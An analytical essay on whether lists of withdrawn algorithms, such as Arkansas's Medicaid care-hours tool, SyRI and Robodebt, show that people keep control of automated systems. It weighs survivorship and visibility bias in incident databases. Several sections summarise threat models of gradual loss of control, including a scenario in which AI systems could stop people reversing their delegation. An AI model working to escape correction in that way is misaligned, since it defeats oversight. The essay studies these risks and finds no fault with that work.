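# Survivorship and visibility bias in counts of withdrawn algorithms as evidence of human control

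## Why withdrawn algorithms are offered as evidence about control

Governments and companies sometimes stop using an algorithm because it harmed people or did not work. Researchers have collected such cases, which can serve as evidence about whether people still control the automated systems that make decisions about them. A case in Arkansas is one of the better documented. In January 2016, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the state began using an algorithm to set the weekly hours of home care that disabled and elderly residents received under Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Nurses had previously set those hours. About 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the program faced cuts, according to the plaintiffs' lawyer in *Medicaid Home-Based Care*. Seven of them sued in January 2017, journalists covered the story,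 and in May 2018 a state court barred the algorithm. Arkansas moved to a different system in 2019.

A reversal, or withdrawal, is a decision to stop building or using an algorithmic system, whether the owner, a court or a government makes it. A reversal count is the number of reversals on a published list. One of the two main lists, in *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024), covers 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which had ended in withdrawal. The paper's term, abandonment, covers only systems dropped because of harm or potential harm, while a reversal can also be the scrapping of a tool because it was useless.

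The Arkansas case counts as a success for the people who fought the algorithm, but several details limit what it proves. The loss of care hours was sudden and easy to measure, though its cause took longer to find. Bradley Ledgerwood, a man with cerebral palsy, had 56 hours of care a week under a nurse's assessment, according to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations Affecting People with Disabilities* (2020), so any smaller number was plainly a cut. The plaintiffs put their average loss at 43 percent, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020) explains that advocates discovered only during the litigation that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, an error that lowered the hours of hundreds of people.

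The remedy was also narrower than the word "reversal" suggests, though a count would record the whole episode as one reversal. The first court order, in February 2017, protected only the seven plaintiffs, and the state went on using the algorithm to assess everyone else for another fifteen months. The May 2018 ruling was based on inadequate public notice, so the state could still adopt the same method again through the proper procedure. According to the lawyer, it took the legislature to rule that out. The replacement also used algorithms, and *Medicaid Home-Based Care* reports that it found about 30 percent of people on the program ineligible for any care. *Disabled Arkansans obtain settlement, program improvements in lawsuit against DHS officials* (Albarado, 2023) reports that three disabled Arkansans sued in 2019 and eventually won a $460,000 settlement. Johnson and colleagues attribute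 that payment to the first algorithm, but the suit concerned its successor.

### What the gradual scenarios lead one to expect

Cases like this matter to the debate over AI risk because of scenarios of gradual loss of control, in which people could lose the ability to steer society as AI systems that pursue imperfect goals take over more decisions.

The best-known version is Part I of *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Christiano argues that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over a short period, such as getting Bob to vote for Alice or reducing the number of crimes people report. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful because it can search through huge numbers of strategies. But trial and error alone can't settle whether Alice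 would help create the society Bob wants. Institutions therefore rely on measurable proxies, and as optimization gets stronger, the proxies stop tracking the goals they stood for. In one of his examples, a police force that aims to reduce complaints and increase reported feelings of security may eventually do so by hiding its failures and suppressing the complaints.

People would notice much of this at first. "For a while we will be able to overcome these problems," Christiano writes, by recognizing them, improving the proxies and imposing restrictions. Later the repair work becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so it also relies on trial and error. In the end, millions of systems pursuing simple goals work against any large attempt at repair. By then many people vaguely sense that something has gone wrong, but educated opinion remains divided because people really are getting richer.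 There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a different way people could lose control. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labor. A government funded by its citizens' taxes, for example, has much more reason to keep them educated and cooperative than one funded by taxes on AI profits. As AI replaces people, both their choices and their labor matter less, and the effects spread between systems because companies that gain from automation can spend their gains on shaping law and public opinion. On this account people might notice very little, because growth, public services and crime figures could all improve while human influence declined. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that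 the process may "subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction", and withdrawing an algorithm is one such mechanism. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose "accumulative" hypothesis the paper cites, expects smaller AI harms to build up and weaken society's resilience until some trigger brings an irreversible collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines gradual loss of control in nearly the same terms.

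All of these accounts describe people losing the power to correct what goes wrong. But if people keep finding harmful systems, tracing the harm to them and shutting them down, even as AI spreads through government and business, they still have that power, and each further year of reversals makes it harder to argue that they are losing it. Jedlička (2026) makes a theoretical version of this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the risks worse but none that holds them back, so that society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Arkansas seems to be a small example of the missing feedback. The cuts angered people, lawyers and reporters got involved, and the state gave up the tool. Jedlička's criticism is slightly too strong, though, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether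 states, markets and culture might check one another. They argue that such checks may only shift the burden, as when a state that redistributes AI wealth gains leverage over the citizens who depend on it.

A run of reversals should trouble some of these authors more than others. Christiano predicts successful repairs in the early phase, so a reversal in 2018 is about as likely on his account as on the view that nothing is wrong, and it does little to favor either. Reversals would count against his account if they kept pace as the systems grew too complicated for their overseers to follow. Even a falling count would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either fewer harmful systems or suppressed complaints, as in his policing example.

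For Kulveit and colleagues, the problem with this evidence is the kind of system that people withdraw. The Arkansas tool contained plain errors, but the drift they describe can continue while every AI system does what its operators asked. Removing every broken tool would barely affect that drift. Chin makes the related point that people largely want the starting hazard, AI that is capable at many tasks. Some of the campaigns that Johnson and colleagues studied did oppose facial recognition and predictive policing on grounds that better accuracy would not address. But I doubt that any campaign has yet persuaded an entire economy to stop using tools that work.

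### Wald's aircraft and a list of casualties

All this assumes that a reversal count tracks how often people correct harmful systems. Lists of cases can mislead on exactly this sort of point, and the standard illustration comes from the Second World War. The US military wanted to add armor to its aircraft and had records of where the returning ones had taken hits. The obvious course was to armor the places with the most holes. Abraham Wald, a statistician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, drew the opposite conclusion. Enemy fire presumably struck every part of an aircraft, so a part with few holes on the returning planes was probably a part where a hit brought the plane down. Survivorship bias is the error Wald avoided: drawing conclusions from the cases that passed a filter while ignoring those that did not. (Retelling has polished the story. Wald's own contribution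 was a set of technical memoranda on how to estimate an aircraft's chance of surviving a hit.)

His method shows what such a correction requires. Suppose 400 aircraft take off and 380 come back, 320 of them unhit, 32 with one hit, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. Assume that only hits bring planes down and that each hit leaves a plane flying with the same probability *q*. The 32 survivors with one hit then stand for 32/*q* aircraft that drew one, the 20 with two hits stand for 20/*q*², and so on. These must add up to the 80 aircraft that did not return untouched:

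32/*q* + 20/*q*² + 4/*q*³ + 2/*q*⁴ + 2/*q*⁵ = 80

The solution is a *q* of about 0.85, so each hit had roughly a 15 percent chance of downing the plane. The calculation uses no data from the wrecks, but it does need the number of planes that took off, 400. For algorithms, there is no complete record of those put into use, and even part of one is hard to get. Osman, Paul and Weil (2025) describe in *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare* how their project requested records from all 50 US states about the algorithms that determine eligibility for home care. Fewer than half produced documents, and the team could examine the algorithms themselves for only five states.

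A list of withdrawn algorithms has a second filter that Wald's records lacked. Ground crews could inspect every plane that landed, but a reversal gets onto a list only if someone noticed the case and publicized it. The resulting distortion is called visibility bias. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, lists the Arkansas case as entry 110. That entry rests on two reports, although by the lawyer's count the algorithm cut care for thousands of people. A similar case that no one reported would have no entry. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that, among cases from the same domain, they chose partly by how much public documentation existed.

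The comparison with Wald is also reversed in one respect. He could see the survivors and had to reason about the losses, whereas a list of scrapped algorithms shows the losses and mostly leaves out systems still running. Some of those systems are harmless or useful. Others do harm that nobody has noticed, or that people have noticed but failed to stop, like the cash-transfer algorithm in Jordan that Johnson and colleagues found still in use despite public criticism. The list also misses some withdrawn systems, since an agency that quietly retires a tool leaves little record of it. The missing cases could therefore include a great deal of uncorrected harm or a great many routine retirements, and we cannot tell which from the list alone.

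### Three claims that a list might support

"People withdraw harmful algorithms" can mean at least three things, which need very different amounts of evidence:

- **The possibility claim:** people were able to reverse some systems.
- **The reliability claim:** people usually reverse the harmful ones.
- **The persistence claim:** people will still be able to reverse such systems later, when there are more of them and they are more capable.

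A single case is enough to show that people can get an algorithm withdrawn, and Arkansas provides one. Visibility bias doesn't weaken this claim, because hidden failures elsewhere don't change the fact that Arkansas withdrew its algorithm. The claim is modest, though, because residents removed one particular algorithm and the state kept using algorithms to decide who got care.

To assess the reliability claim, we need to know how many harmful systems there were to reverse. Johnson and colleagues' figure of 24 out of 40, or 60 percent, can't be read as a success rate because their set included only systems that someone had already called to end. The wider evidence from home care is not reassuring. Osman and colleagues point out that when an individual wins an appeal against an automated decision, the algorithm stays the same and the next person has to appeal too. In May 2026, eight years after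 the Arkansas ruling, the National Health Law Program, a US legal advocacy group, listed a new lawsuit against Nebraska over an assessment system that uses an algorithm to cut home care.

The gradual scenarios contradict the claim that human control will persist, which a list of past reversals can support only by extrapolation. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating work to something like 100 billion AI employees. By then people would have no other options, the system could stop anyone who tried to undo the arrangement, and "eventually, you're not going to be able to roll back those changes." He also allowed, in the comments under *What failure looks like*, that the period in which people lose control could look quite brief to an onlooker. If so, the count of reversals could stay high until shortly before it stopped being evidence of control. Carl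 Shulman, another writer on AI risk, replied there that he expected one of two extremes. Either people have fairly well aligned AI and use it to undo things like manipulative click-maximizing, or they have lost the power to reverse such things and go on to lose nearly everything else.

The persistence claim probably depends less on the number of past reversals than on what made them possible. One Arkansas beneficiary wrote to ask the state to turn the algorithm off and go back to assessment by people. This was practical in 2016 because the nurses who had done the assessments the year before were still there.

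## The case that reversals show people are still in control

The main critics of the gradual scenarios hardly mention withdrawn algorithms, though they could use them as evidence. They argue instead from the history of protest, from earlier experience with computers, or from what people could do with AI that behaves well. The case that reversals show continuing control has to connect these arguments to actual withdrawals, and none of the critics fully does so.

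### Opposition that the scenarios leave out

Jedlička finds opposition missing from the scenarios. In his account, it begins with what people believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. A shared belief can give them a common cause, and organized groups then change how the technology is used. In a note about layoffs, he says that whether AI actually caused them matters less than who or what the public blames.

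That remark supports the optimists' case, because it means people can resist a harmful technology before anyone has proved what it did. It also means that people can force a withdrawal because of a false belief, which would be evidence that the public has power over a system, but not that the public understands it.

His examples are mostly of resistance that did not lead to a reversal, and he cites no withdrawn algorithm. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to protest against power looms, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. His present-day examples are hunger strikes, attempts to poison the data that AI companies train on, and the Writers Guild of America's fight for rules on AI in its 2023 contract. He grants that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect and that current protests are too small to stop AI from spreading. Withdrawn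 algorithms would have supported his case better, since the Arkansas plaintiffs, unlike the Luddites, got the algorithm they opposed switched off.

Jedlička also does not predict that people will stay in control. He expects backlash in some places and something like disempowerment in others. Some mechanisms he describes would make reversal harder. Sunk costs and routines can lock an organization into a technology, and people whose jobs depend on AI could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" to defend it. He writes that societies have often escaped technological traps, but that "we should not succumb to survivorship bias" by expecting the same luck with AI that is smarter than people.

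### Dantzig's diet

In *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019), a post on the online forum LessWrong, a user called Grue_Slinky argued from experience that whenever people invent a new way of solving problems, they try it on everything, soon find out where it gives bad answers, and stop using it there. In Grue_Slinky's view, this trial and error rarely does large-scale harm, and anyone who expects machine learning to turn out differently should explain why.

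Grue_Slinky's example is a diet that the mathematician George Dantzig planned by computer, a story Dantzig told in *The Diet Problem* (1990). In the late 1940s he devised the simplex method, a procedure for linear programming, which means choosing quantities that make some total as large or as small as possible within fixed limits. An early test was to find the cheapest diet that met a person's nutritional needs. Nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 days of work on it and found a diet costing $39.69 a year, 24 cents less than the one the economist George Stigler had found by a shortcut.

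In the early 1950s Dantzig was working at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, when his doctor advised him to lose weight. He decided to let RAND's IBM 701 computer plan his meals from a list of more than 500 foods. The menu had to meet his nutritional needs on fewer than 1,500 calories a day. Since the trouble with diets is hunger, it also had to make him feel as full as possible. He measured fullness by the weight of the food without its water, so the computer maximized

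(*w*₁ − *h*₁)*x*₁ + (*w*₂ − *h*₂)*x*₂ + …

where *x* is the amount of each food, *w* is the weight of one unit of it, and *h* is the weight of the water in that unit.

Dantzig told his wife, Anne, to cook the computer's menus, starting that evening. She found the first menu odd but possible, except for 500 gallons of vinegar. The data listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so every gallon counted as solid food. Dantzig decided that vinegar wasn't a food. The next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four of them in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. His doctor explained that the nutritional requirements set no maximum for salt because most people had enough sense not to eat too much, so Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day. The next menu included two pounds of bran, and after he capped the bran, the one after that included two pounds of blackstrap molasses.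 Anne then put him on a diet of her own, and he lost 22 pounds.

In Grue_Slinky's version, Dantzig finally falls back on a common-sense diet. According to Dantzig, Anne had studied the menus and found some good ideas in them. Dantzig's ending suits the argument even better, because Anne kept what was useful in the tool and dropped the rest.

But nobody could have missed this failure. Five hundred gallons of vinegar weigh about two tons, and Dantzig, who had built the model to plan his own diet, saw the result before supper. The model treated fullness as directly proportional to the amount of each food and set no limit on any food, so one wrong number in the table produced an absurd menu. A smaller error, such as slightly understating the water in cabbage, might have put too much cabbage in his diet for months. The vendor's error in Arkansas was also harder to spot, because the cuts alone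 didn't reveal it.

Replies under the post raised further differences. Dantzig's computer only made recommendations, which he could ignore, whereas Christiano has in mind systems that act on their own and can do damage before anyone looks. Christiano also describes a world where AI runs most of the economy, which has no precedent.

Grue_Slinky separately objected that, with so much machine learning already in use by 2019, signs of gradual failure should have been visible, and there didn't seem to be any. This objection is hard to reconcile with the argument from reversals, because each algorithm that people withdraw because of harm is a sign that something had gone wrong as well as that someone stopped it.

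### Reversal as a test of control

The link between reversal and control comes from Carl Shulman's exchange with Christiano under *What failure looks like*. In the failures Christiano thought most likely, people solve enough of the alignment problem to prevent overt disasters, such as machines killing people, and have AI systems that help defend them against other AI systems. Things still go wrong while everything looks fine on video, and people could see the problem only by understanding facts too complicated for them.

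Shulman doubted that the world could stay in such a halfway state, because people with fairly aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI. He therefore expected people either to largely reverse things like Facebook's click-maximizing or to lose control almost entirely.

If he is right, a reversal is strong evidence that people still have control. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that people have control and that they are losing it. To use invented numbers, the chance of seeing a harmful system reversed over some period might be 90 percent if people have control and 10 percent if they don't. Seeing a reversal then shifts the odds from even to nine to one in favor of control. But on Christiano's account, people go on fixing problems for a while after they start to lose control, so the chance of a reversal during that early period might be 80 percent. The same reversal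 then shifts the odds only to nine to eight. A reversal's value as evidence therefore depends almost entirely on whether halfway states last.

Shulman didn't propose counting withdrawn algorithms. He imagined people using aligned AI to make reversals, whereas lawyers, reporters and protesters brought about the withdrawals so far. His example, click-maximizing feeds, is also much harder to get rid of than the Arkansas tool, which served one state program. The feeds earn a great deal of money and have users who keep coming back, so the withdrawal of the Arkansas tool is weak evidence that people could get rid of them.

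He also allowed for a patchwork in which, for example, AI systems take over the United States and China while Japan's remain under human control. Steady reversals in Japan could then make the worldwide total look healthy even though people in the other two countries had already lost control.

### How correction is supposed to work

In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favor audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and designs that let people undo what a system has done. They have little faith in having a person approve every decision, because that person tends to approve without checking, or a less careful competitor wins. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, they write, the result would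 be "immediate shutdown and redesign". They argue that such a system would never get to make important decisions, because organizations first test systems where less is at stake.

Their real cases come from self-driving cars. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than its cautious rival Waymo and had worse safety results. It lost its license, fell behind, and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think that poor safety helped cause both failures, and that the standing threat of losing a license restrained companies. If so, a count of reversals could understate control, since a regulator that can credibly order a withdrawal may seldom need to.

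Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this kind of correction does not always work. After a crash, it is fairly easy to tell whether the product failed, and the company's reputation suffers at once. With social media recommendation algorithms, attribution is "extremely hard", researchers still disagree about the harm, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. The click-maximizing that Shulman expected people to reverse is therefore a leading example of what the mechanisms they describe have so far failed to correct. They also leave military AI out of their analysis.

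Their later essay, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), makes correction after deployment still more important. They oppose sweeping restrictions on AI and favor resilience, which means preparing now to cope with whatever goes wrong. Stephen Downes, a writer on education and technology who doesn't really agree with them, highlights their complaint that such restrictions usually target expected harms rather than demonstrated ones. But if governments wait for demonstrated harms, someone has to demonstrate them early enough for a withdrawal to help. The essay also discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, so part of what the argument relies on is not yet in place.

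### The argument from the record

The full argument for control goes roughly like this:

1. People organize against technology that they believe is hurting them. (Jedlička argues this.)
2. Companies and regulators shut down systems that visibly misbehave. (Narayanan and Kapoor argue this.)
3. People who had lost control would be unable to reverse much. (Shulman argues this, about a future with far more capable AI.)
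4. People have in fact got algorithms withdrawn by several routes, in several countries, and against the wishes of governments. (The cases are public, but none of these authors collects them.)
5. So people still have control, and they don't depend on any one institution to keep it. (None of these authors draws this conclusion from withdrawn algorithms.)

Examples of reversals are easy to find. In February 2020 a Dutch court ruled that the law behind SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, violated the right to private life. That August the British government dropped an algorithm that had lowered many English students' exam grades, four days after the results came out and shortly after the education secretary had ruled out a U-turn. Los Angeles police ended a program that scored people as likely offenders in April 2019, a month after the department's inspector general had criticized it.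 In November 2019 the Australian government gave up the core of Robodebt, a scheme that used averaged income figures to claim back welfare payments, and conceded a court challenge to it. Owners also withdraw systems on their own, often for ordinary reasons such as cost. Amazon stopped work on a hiring tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", and the public learned of it only later, from reporters.

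Several routes are better than one because an auditor may catch what a court misses. If each of four routes independently had a 30 percent chance of stopping a given harmful system, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent. But the routes aren't independent. Lawyers need clients who know that something happened to them, reporters often find their stories in lawsuits, and politicians respond to the reporters. If none of the four can work until the harm is known, and it becomes known in 40 percent of cases, the overall chance drops to about 30 percent.

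The strongest evidence comes from cases in which officials resisted. Amazon's decision is evidence that Amazon controls its own tools, which few people doubted. The British and Australian governments wanted to keep their systems but lost to students, welfare recipients and lawyers. Those cases are good evidence for the possibility claim, that people were able to reverse some systems. They extend it well beyond one US state and show that a system can be reversed without its owner's agreement.

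Reversals are weaker evidence for the reliability claim, that people usually reverse harmful systems. Public complaints about Robodebt were widespread by early 2017, yet the Australian government kept the scheme going for almost three more years while it pursued hundreds of thousands of people for money. Robodebt would still count as a success in a tally of reversals. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison suggests a narrower, more plausible claim, that people tend to reverse a system when the harm is sudden, they can trace it to a product, and someone has the authority to shut the product down. Self-driving cars meet those conditions, unlike social media feeds, but no one knows how many of the other algorithms in use do.

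Only Shulman's argument bears directly on the persistence claim, that people will still be able to reverse such systems later. It suggests watching for reversals of systems that make money for powerful owners and that many people have come to rely on. Jedlička's point about lock-in gives a reason to expect fewer such reversals as dependence grows. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if adoption became fast enough, regulators might not be able to step in before it was too late, so their optimism depends on the pace of adoption, which could change.

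The algorithms withdrawn so far also had alternatives available. The British government could drop its grading algorithm within days because schools had already sent in the grades that teachers thought their students would have earned. Arkansas still had the nurses who used to do the work. A reversal would be much better evidence that control can last if those people had left and nobody had trained replacements, but none of the cases above is like that.

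## The case that the lists record only harms people could see

The people who won reversals in Britain, Australia and Arkansas knew that something had happened to them. Much of the harm in the gradual scenarios would be spread thinly over many people or a long time, with no single event or obvious victim. If such harm seldom leads to a reversal, the lists could keep growing while people lost control of whatever was harder to see.

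Most of the evidence for this argument comes from research on databases of AI incidents. That research is mainly about how a harm gets into a database, but anyone who compiles a list of withdrawn algorithms faces the same obstacles.

### From a harm to an entry

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the way into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters:

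1. Detection: the harm occurs and someone could detect it.
2. Attribution: people recognize it as an AI failure.
3. Recording: someone makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definitions.

Before a reversal can be listed, someone with authority also has to stop the system. People must notice the harm, trace it to the system, publicize it and get that person to act, and then a researcher must record the reversal.

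Harms often go undetected because people don't know that the algorithm exists. Pittsburgh tried out a predictive policing algorithm for more than a year before a public report revealed it, as Johnson and colleagues recount, and the New York police had a contract with Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, for months before critics found out. In their cases, algorithms in consumer products were withdrawn faster than algorithms that organizations used to make decisions about other people. Someone insulted by a chatbot reads the insult, but a family flagged by a child welfare tool may meet a social worker without learning that the tool was involved.

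Even people who know exactly what they lost can be unable to trace the loss to an algorithm. In Jordan, officials won't release the poverty indicators that the cash-transfer algorithm uses, so a family that gets no money has little chance of checking the result. Tracing a harm can also take a lot of money and time. Lawyers for Medicaid beneficiaries in Idaho spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to reach a settlement over an algorithm that had cut home care. In Missouri, nurses, legal aid groups and researchers filled out assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect them. People would seldom go to that much trouble over a harm that was small for each of them.

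Some harms leave records that are never made public. Mengesha and colleagues, for example, consider chatbots' replies to people thinking about suicide or self-harm too diffuse, private or personal for reports of individual incidents to capture. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, point out that companies have neither a duty nor an incentive to publish the problems they find while building and testing their products. Students and employees may also hide their unauthorized use of AI.

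Reporting laws have done little to change this so far. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to national authorities, but nobody has a mandate to combine the reports or publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to a handful of leading developers and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events. Neither law requires public disclosure or would have covered a state agency's tool for allocating home care. As of May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, no other jurisdiction required reports of AI incidents.

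Publicity doesn't guarantee that anyone acts. In 2023, the editors of the AI Incident Database began tagging public responses from the organizations responsible for an incident. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found tagged responses for only 48 of the database's 962 incidents, and 97 percent of the tagged reports did not meet the editors' own definition of a response. Knowing whom to blame didn't seem to help. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and deployed the system drew little or no formal response, while anonymous deepfakes prompted the strongest demands for new laws. However, these figures count public acknowledgements, and a company can fix or drop a system without making one.

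The recording of harms depends on a small number of people. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that four named individuals had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database by May 2024. Submitters are volunteers and receive no reward. The most common sources were The Guardian, The Verge and The New York Times. By 2026 the database had 123 named contributors, but Mengesha and colleagues found that most of them submitted articles they happened to come across.

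Richards and colleagues think that contributors submit only a very small fraction of the AI incidents the media report, and that the media prefer surprising and controversial ones. One prolific contributor told them of searching for articles about an incident until new ones added nothing or time ran out. Seven incidents concern the police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues suspect that the focus on police technology partly reflects the interests of a small team of editors who submitted many of the reports. They write that such data typically reflects "reporting behaviour more than occurrence".

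A different way of collecting incidents produces a very different count. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news articles automatically and uses language models to identify those that describe an incident. It held 9,218 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues looked, about six times as many as the 1,460 in the AI Incident Database. Part of the gap is probably double counting, since the monitor groups articles within a four-day window and can enter one event several times if coverage continues. Both collections depend on the news, so neither is likely to contain a harm that no reporter has heard of.

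### Harm without an event

The last filter, scope, is especially likely to exclude diffuse harm. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event". The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository, another public collection, requires an event to be "sudden". Li and colleagues, who drew 499 generative AI incidents from these two collections, conclude that harms that build up over time without a single triggering event are unlikely to appear in either. Their examples include the loss of human creativity and critical thinking, and global warming, which people can measure only over months or years.

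Leaving out harms that are hard to see affects researchers' conclusions as well as their case counts. Li and colleagues mainly found that most generative AI incidents hurt people who hadn't used the system, such as the subjects of deepfakes. They acknowledge that slow harms like dependence on chatbots, isolation and weakened critical thinking may fall largely on users, and that counting those harms could change the balance. Someone who took the incidents as a fair sample might therefore do too little to protect users.

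Counts of AI harms to children have the same problem. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. Sexualization was the most common type of direct harm, with 316 cases. They warn against reading the counts as a ranking of what hurts children most, because harms such as emotional dependence "accumulate privately and rarely generate a discrete reportable event". Their definition of an incident, a discrete event or episode that became public, also tends to leave out such harms.

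In practice the definitions are looser than they sound. The Arkansas algorithm has an entry in the AI Incident Database although it cut people's care for more than two years. The OECD's current definition covers a "series of events" and even a "circumstance", while the earlier version quoted by Agarwal and Nene covered only an event. The monitor's software also includes articles about general patterns. One 2025 entry in the AI Incident Database is based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking. The lists can therefore include a diffuse harm if someone has already published a total.

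Mengesha and colleagues sort harms by their chance of getting through all six filters. They argue that the biases at each stage multiply, so a harm slightly disadvantaged at every stage may have very little chance overall. The chance is high for a shocking reply from a chatbot in the United States, if the reply spreads on social media and the company issues a statement, and for a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates. It is moderate for bias that people challenge in court, problems that turn up in academic surveys, and incidents involving terrorism, which governments may suppress for national security reasons.

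Their example of a low chance is a credit-scoring model that marks down people in certain postcodes, in a country where English isn't the main language. An applicant knows that a lender has turned her down, but not that the same thing is happening to her neighbors. Nobody has the money to bring a claim, no journalist reports on it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

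The example is hypothetical, and more or less has to be, because a real case that could be cited would have been noticed. The harmful model does get withdrawn, which makes it an odd example of people losing control. But the lender didn't replace it because of the harm, so the new model could easily learn the same pattern from the same lending records. A complete count of withdrawals would include this one, although nobody deliberately corrected anything.

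On this scale, many of the best-known reversals began with harms that have only a moderate chance of being listed. People fought the Arkansas algorithm, SyRI and Robodebt in court, and none of those cases began with a viral post or a crash. The lists therefore include less sensational harms that were hard to prove, as long as the victims knew that they had lost something and could find a lawyer.

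### How researchers compiled the two lists

The larger of the two main lists comes from the Data Justice Lab, a research group that studies how governments and companies use data. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found 61 automated systems that government agencies had paused or cancelled. They asked researchers and civil society organizations in several countries for examples, and they ran keyword searches of the media, government documents and institutions' websites. They did most of this work between February and September 2020.

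The list's compilers say it may not be exhaustive and that they partly wanted to learn what was easy to find in public. They searched for systems in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States. The list has 33 systems from North America and none from Asia, Africa or Latin America, which reflects where they looked.

The 61 cases also differ in kind. Agencies cancelled 31 of the systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were advance bans or moratoriums, many on police use of facial recognition. The detection chain fits the 31 best, because those systems had been making or informing decisions about people. Of these 31, 17 had drawn investigative or critical media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge. At least four systems are in both groups, and as many as 13 could be in neither.

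Redden and colleagues conclude from this that when an agency cancels a system already in use, the decision usually follows critical coverage, legal action or a review. Their method makes that conclusion hard to judge, because a search of the media and official documents will mainly find cancellations that reporters and officials wrote about. If publicity causes cancellations, harmful systems that no one writes about will mostly stay in use. But if publicity only makes cancellations findable, agencies may be dropping many other systems that never reach a list.

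Johnson and colleagues' cases give some reason to think that publicity itself prompts algorithm owners to act. Oregon's Department of Human Services had spent four years piloting a tool that predicted child maltreatment. It decided to stop two weeks after an Associated Press story about such tools, and after a US senator had asked it about racial bias. Zoom's virtual backgrounds worked worse for people with darker skin, and the company didn't respond to complaints until one went viral. More generally, algorithm owners answered highly visible criticism sooner than obscure criticism. But every campaign in the set had received enough attention for Johnson and colleagues to find it, so they could only compare more publicity with less. They had no group of harmful systems that nobody had criticized.

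The way they chose cases increased the dependence on publicity. They began with cases they knew from research articles, then read every incident posted before 2024 in three databases, including the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They also consulted experts and, because American and European cases dominated, searched for others in countries such as Korea, Argentina and India. They kept 40 cases that covered different fields and had enough public sources for a detailed timeline. They were therefore less likely to find cases missing from the databases, and could still exclude a case they found if it had few public sources.

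The account of how algorithms fall has the same starting point. Johnson and colleagues divide it into six phases, which can repeat or overlap:

- discovery, when the public learns that an algorithm exists or does harm;
- diagnosis, when critics gather evidence about it;
- dissemination, when they spread the word;
- dialogue, when the owner responds, or refuses to;
- decision, when someone with power over the algorithm repairs it, abandons it or leaves it alone;
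- death, when the owner phases it out and the people it hurt seek redress.

An algorithm that nobody discovers never enters this process. The phases describe what happened to the 24 algorithms that people got rid of and, up to the decision, to the 16 still in use. We can't learn from them how many others were never discovered.

Much can also remain hidden after an algorithm is abandoned. Johnson and colleagues count a product that many organizations use as abandoned if at least one of them has dropped it. PredPol, a tool that predicts where crimes will occur, lost its contracts with Los Angeles, Palo Alto and other cities. Public records requests later revealed that it still had contracts with dozens of US cities, many of them previously undisclosed. The company changed its name to Geolitica, and the maker of ShotSpotter eventually bought some of its technology. The list records one abandoned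 algorithm, although most of its use continued out of sight. The harm from past decisions usually wasn't undone either. Employers didn't reconsider the applicants an abandoned hiring tool had rejected, as far as Johnson and colleagues could tell, and agencies didn't reopen child welfare cases.

### What the filters leave open

The filters show that the lists are incomplete, but not that much harm is missing from them. The databases would contain few cases of diffuse harm if AI systems did very little of it, but also if they did a great deal and hardly anyone noticed. We therefore can't tell from the scarcity of such cases which is true.

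The argument therefore works better as a criticism of the reliability claim than as evidence for gradual loss of control. The credit-scoring example shows only how a harm could escape the lists. Showing that many do requires an estimate of how many, and the filters alone don't provide one.

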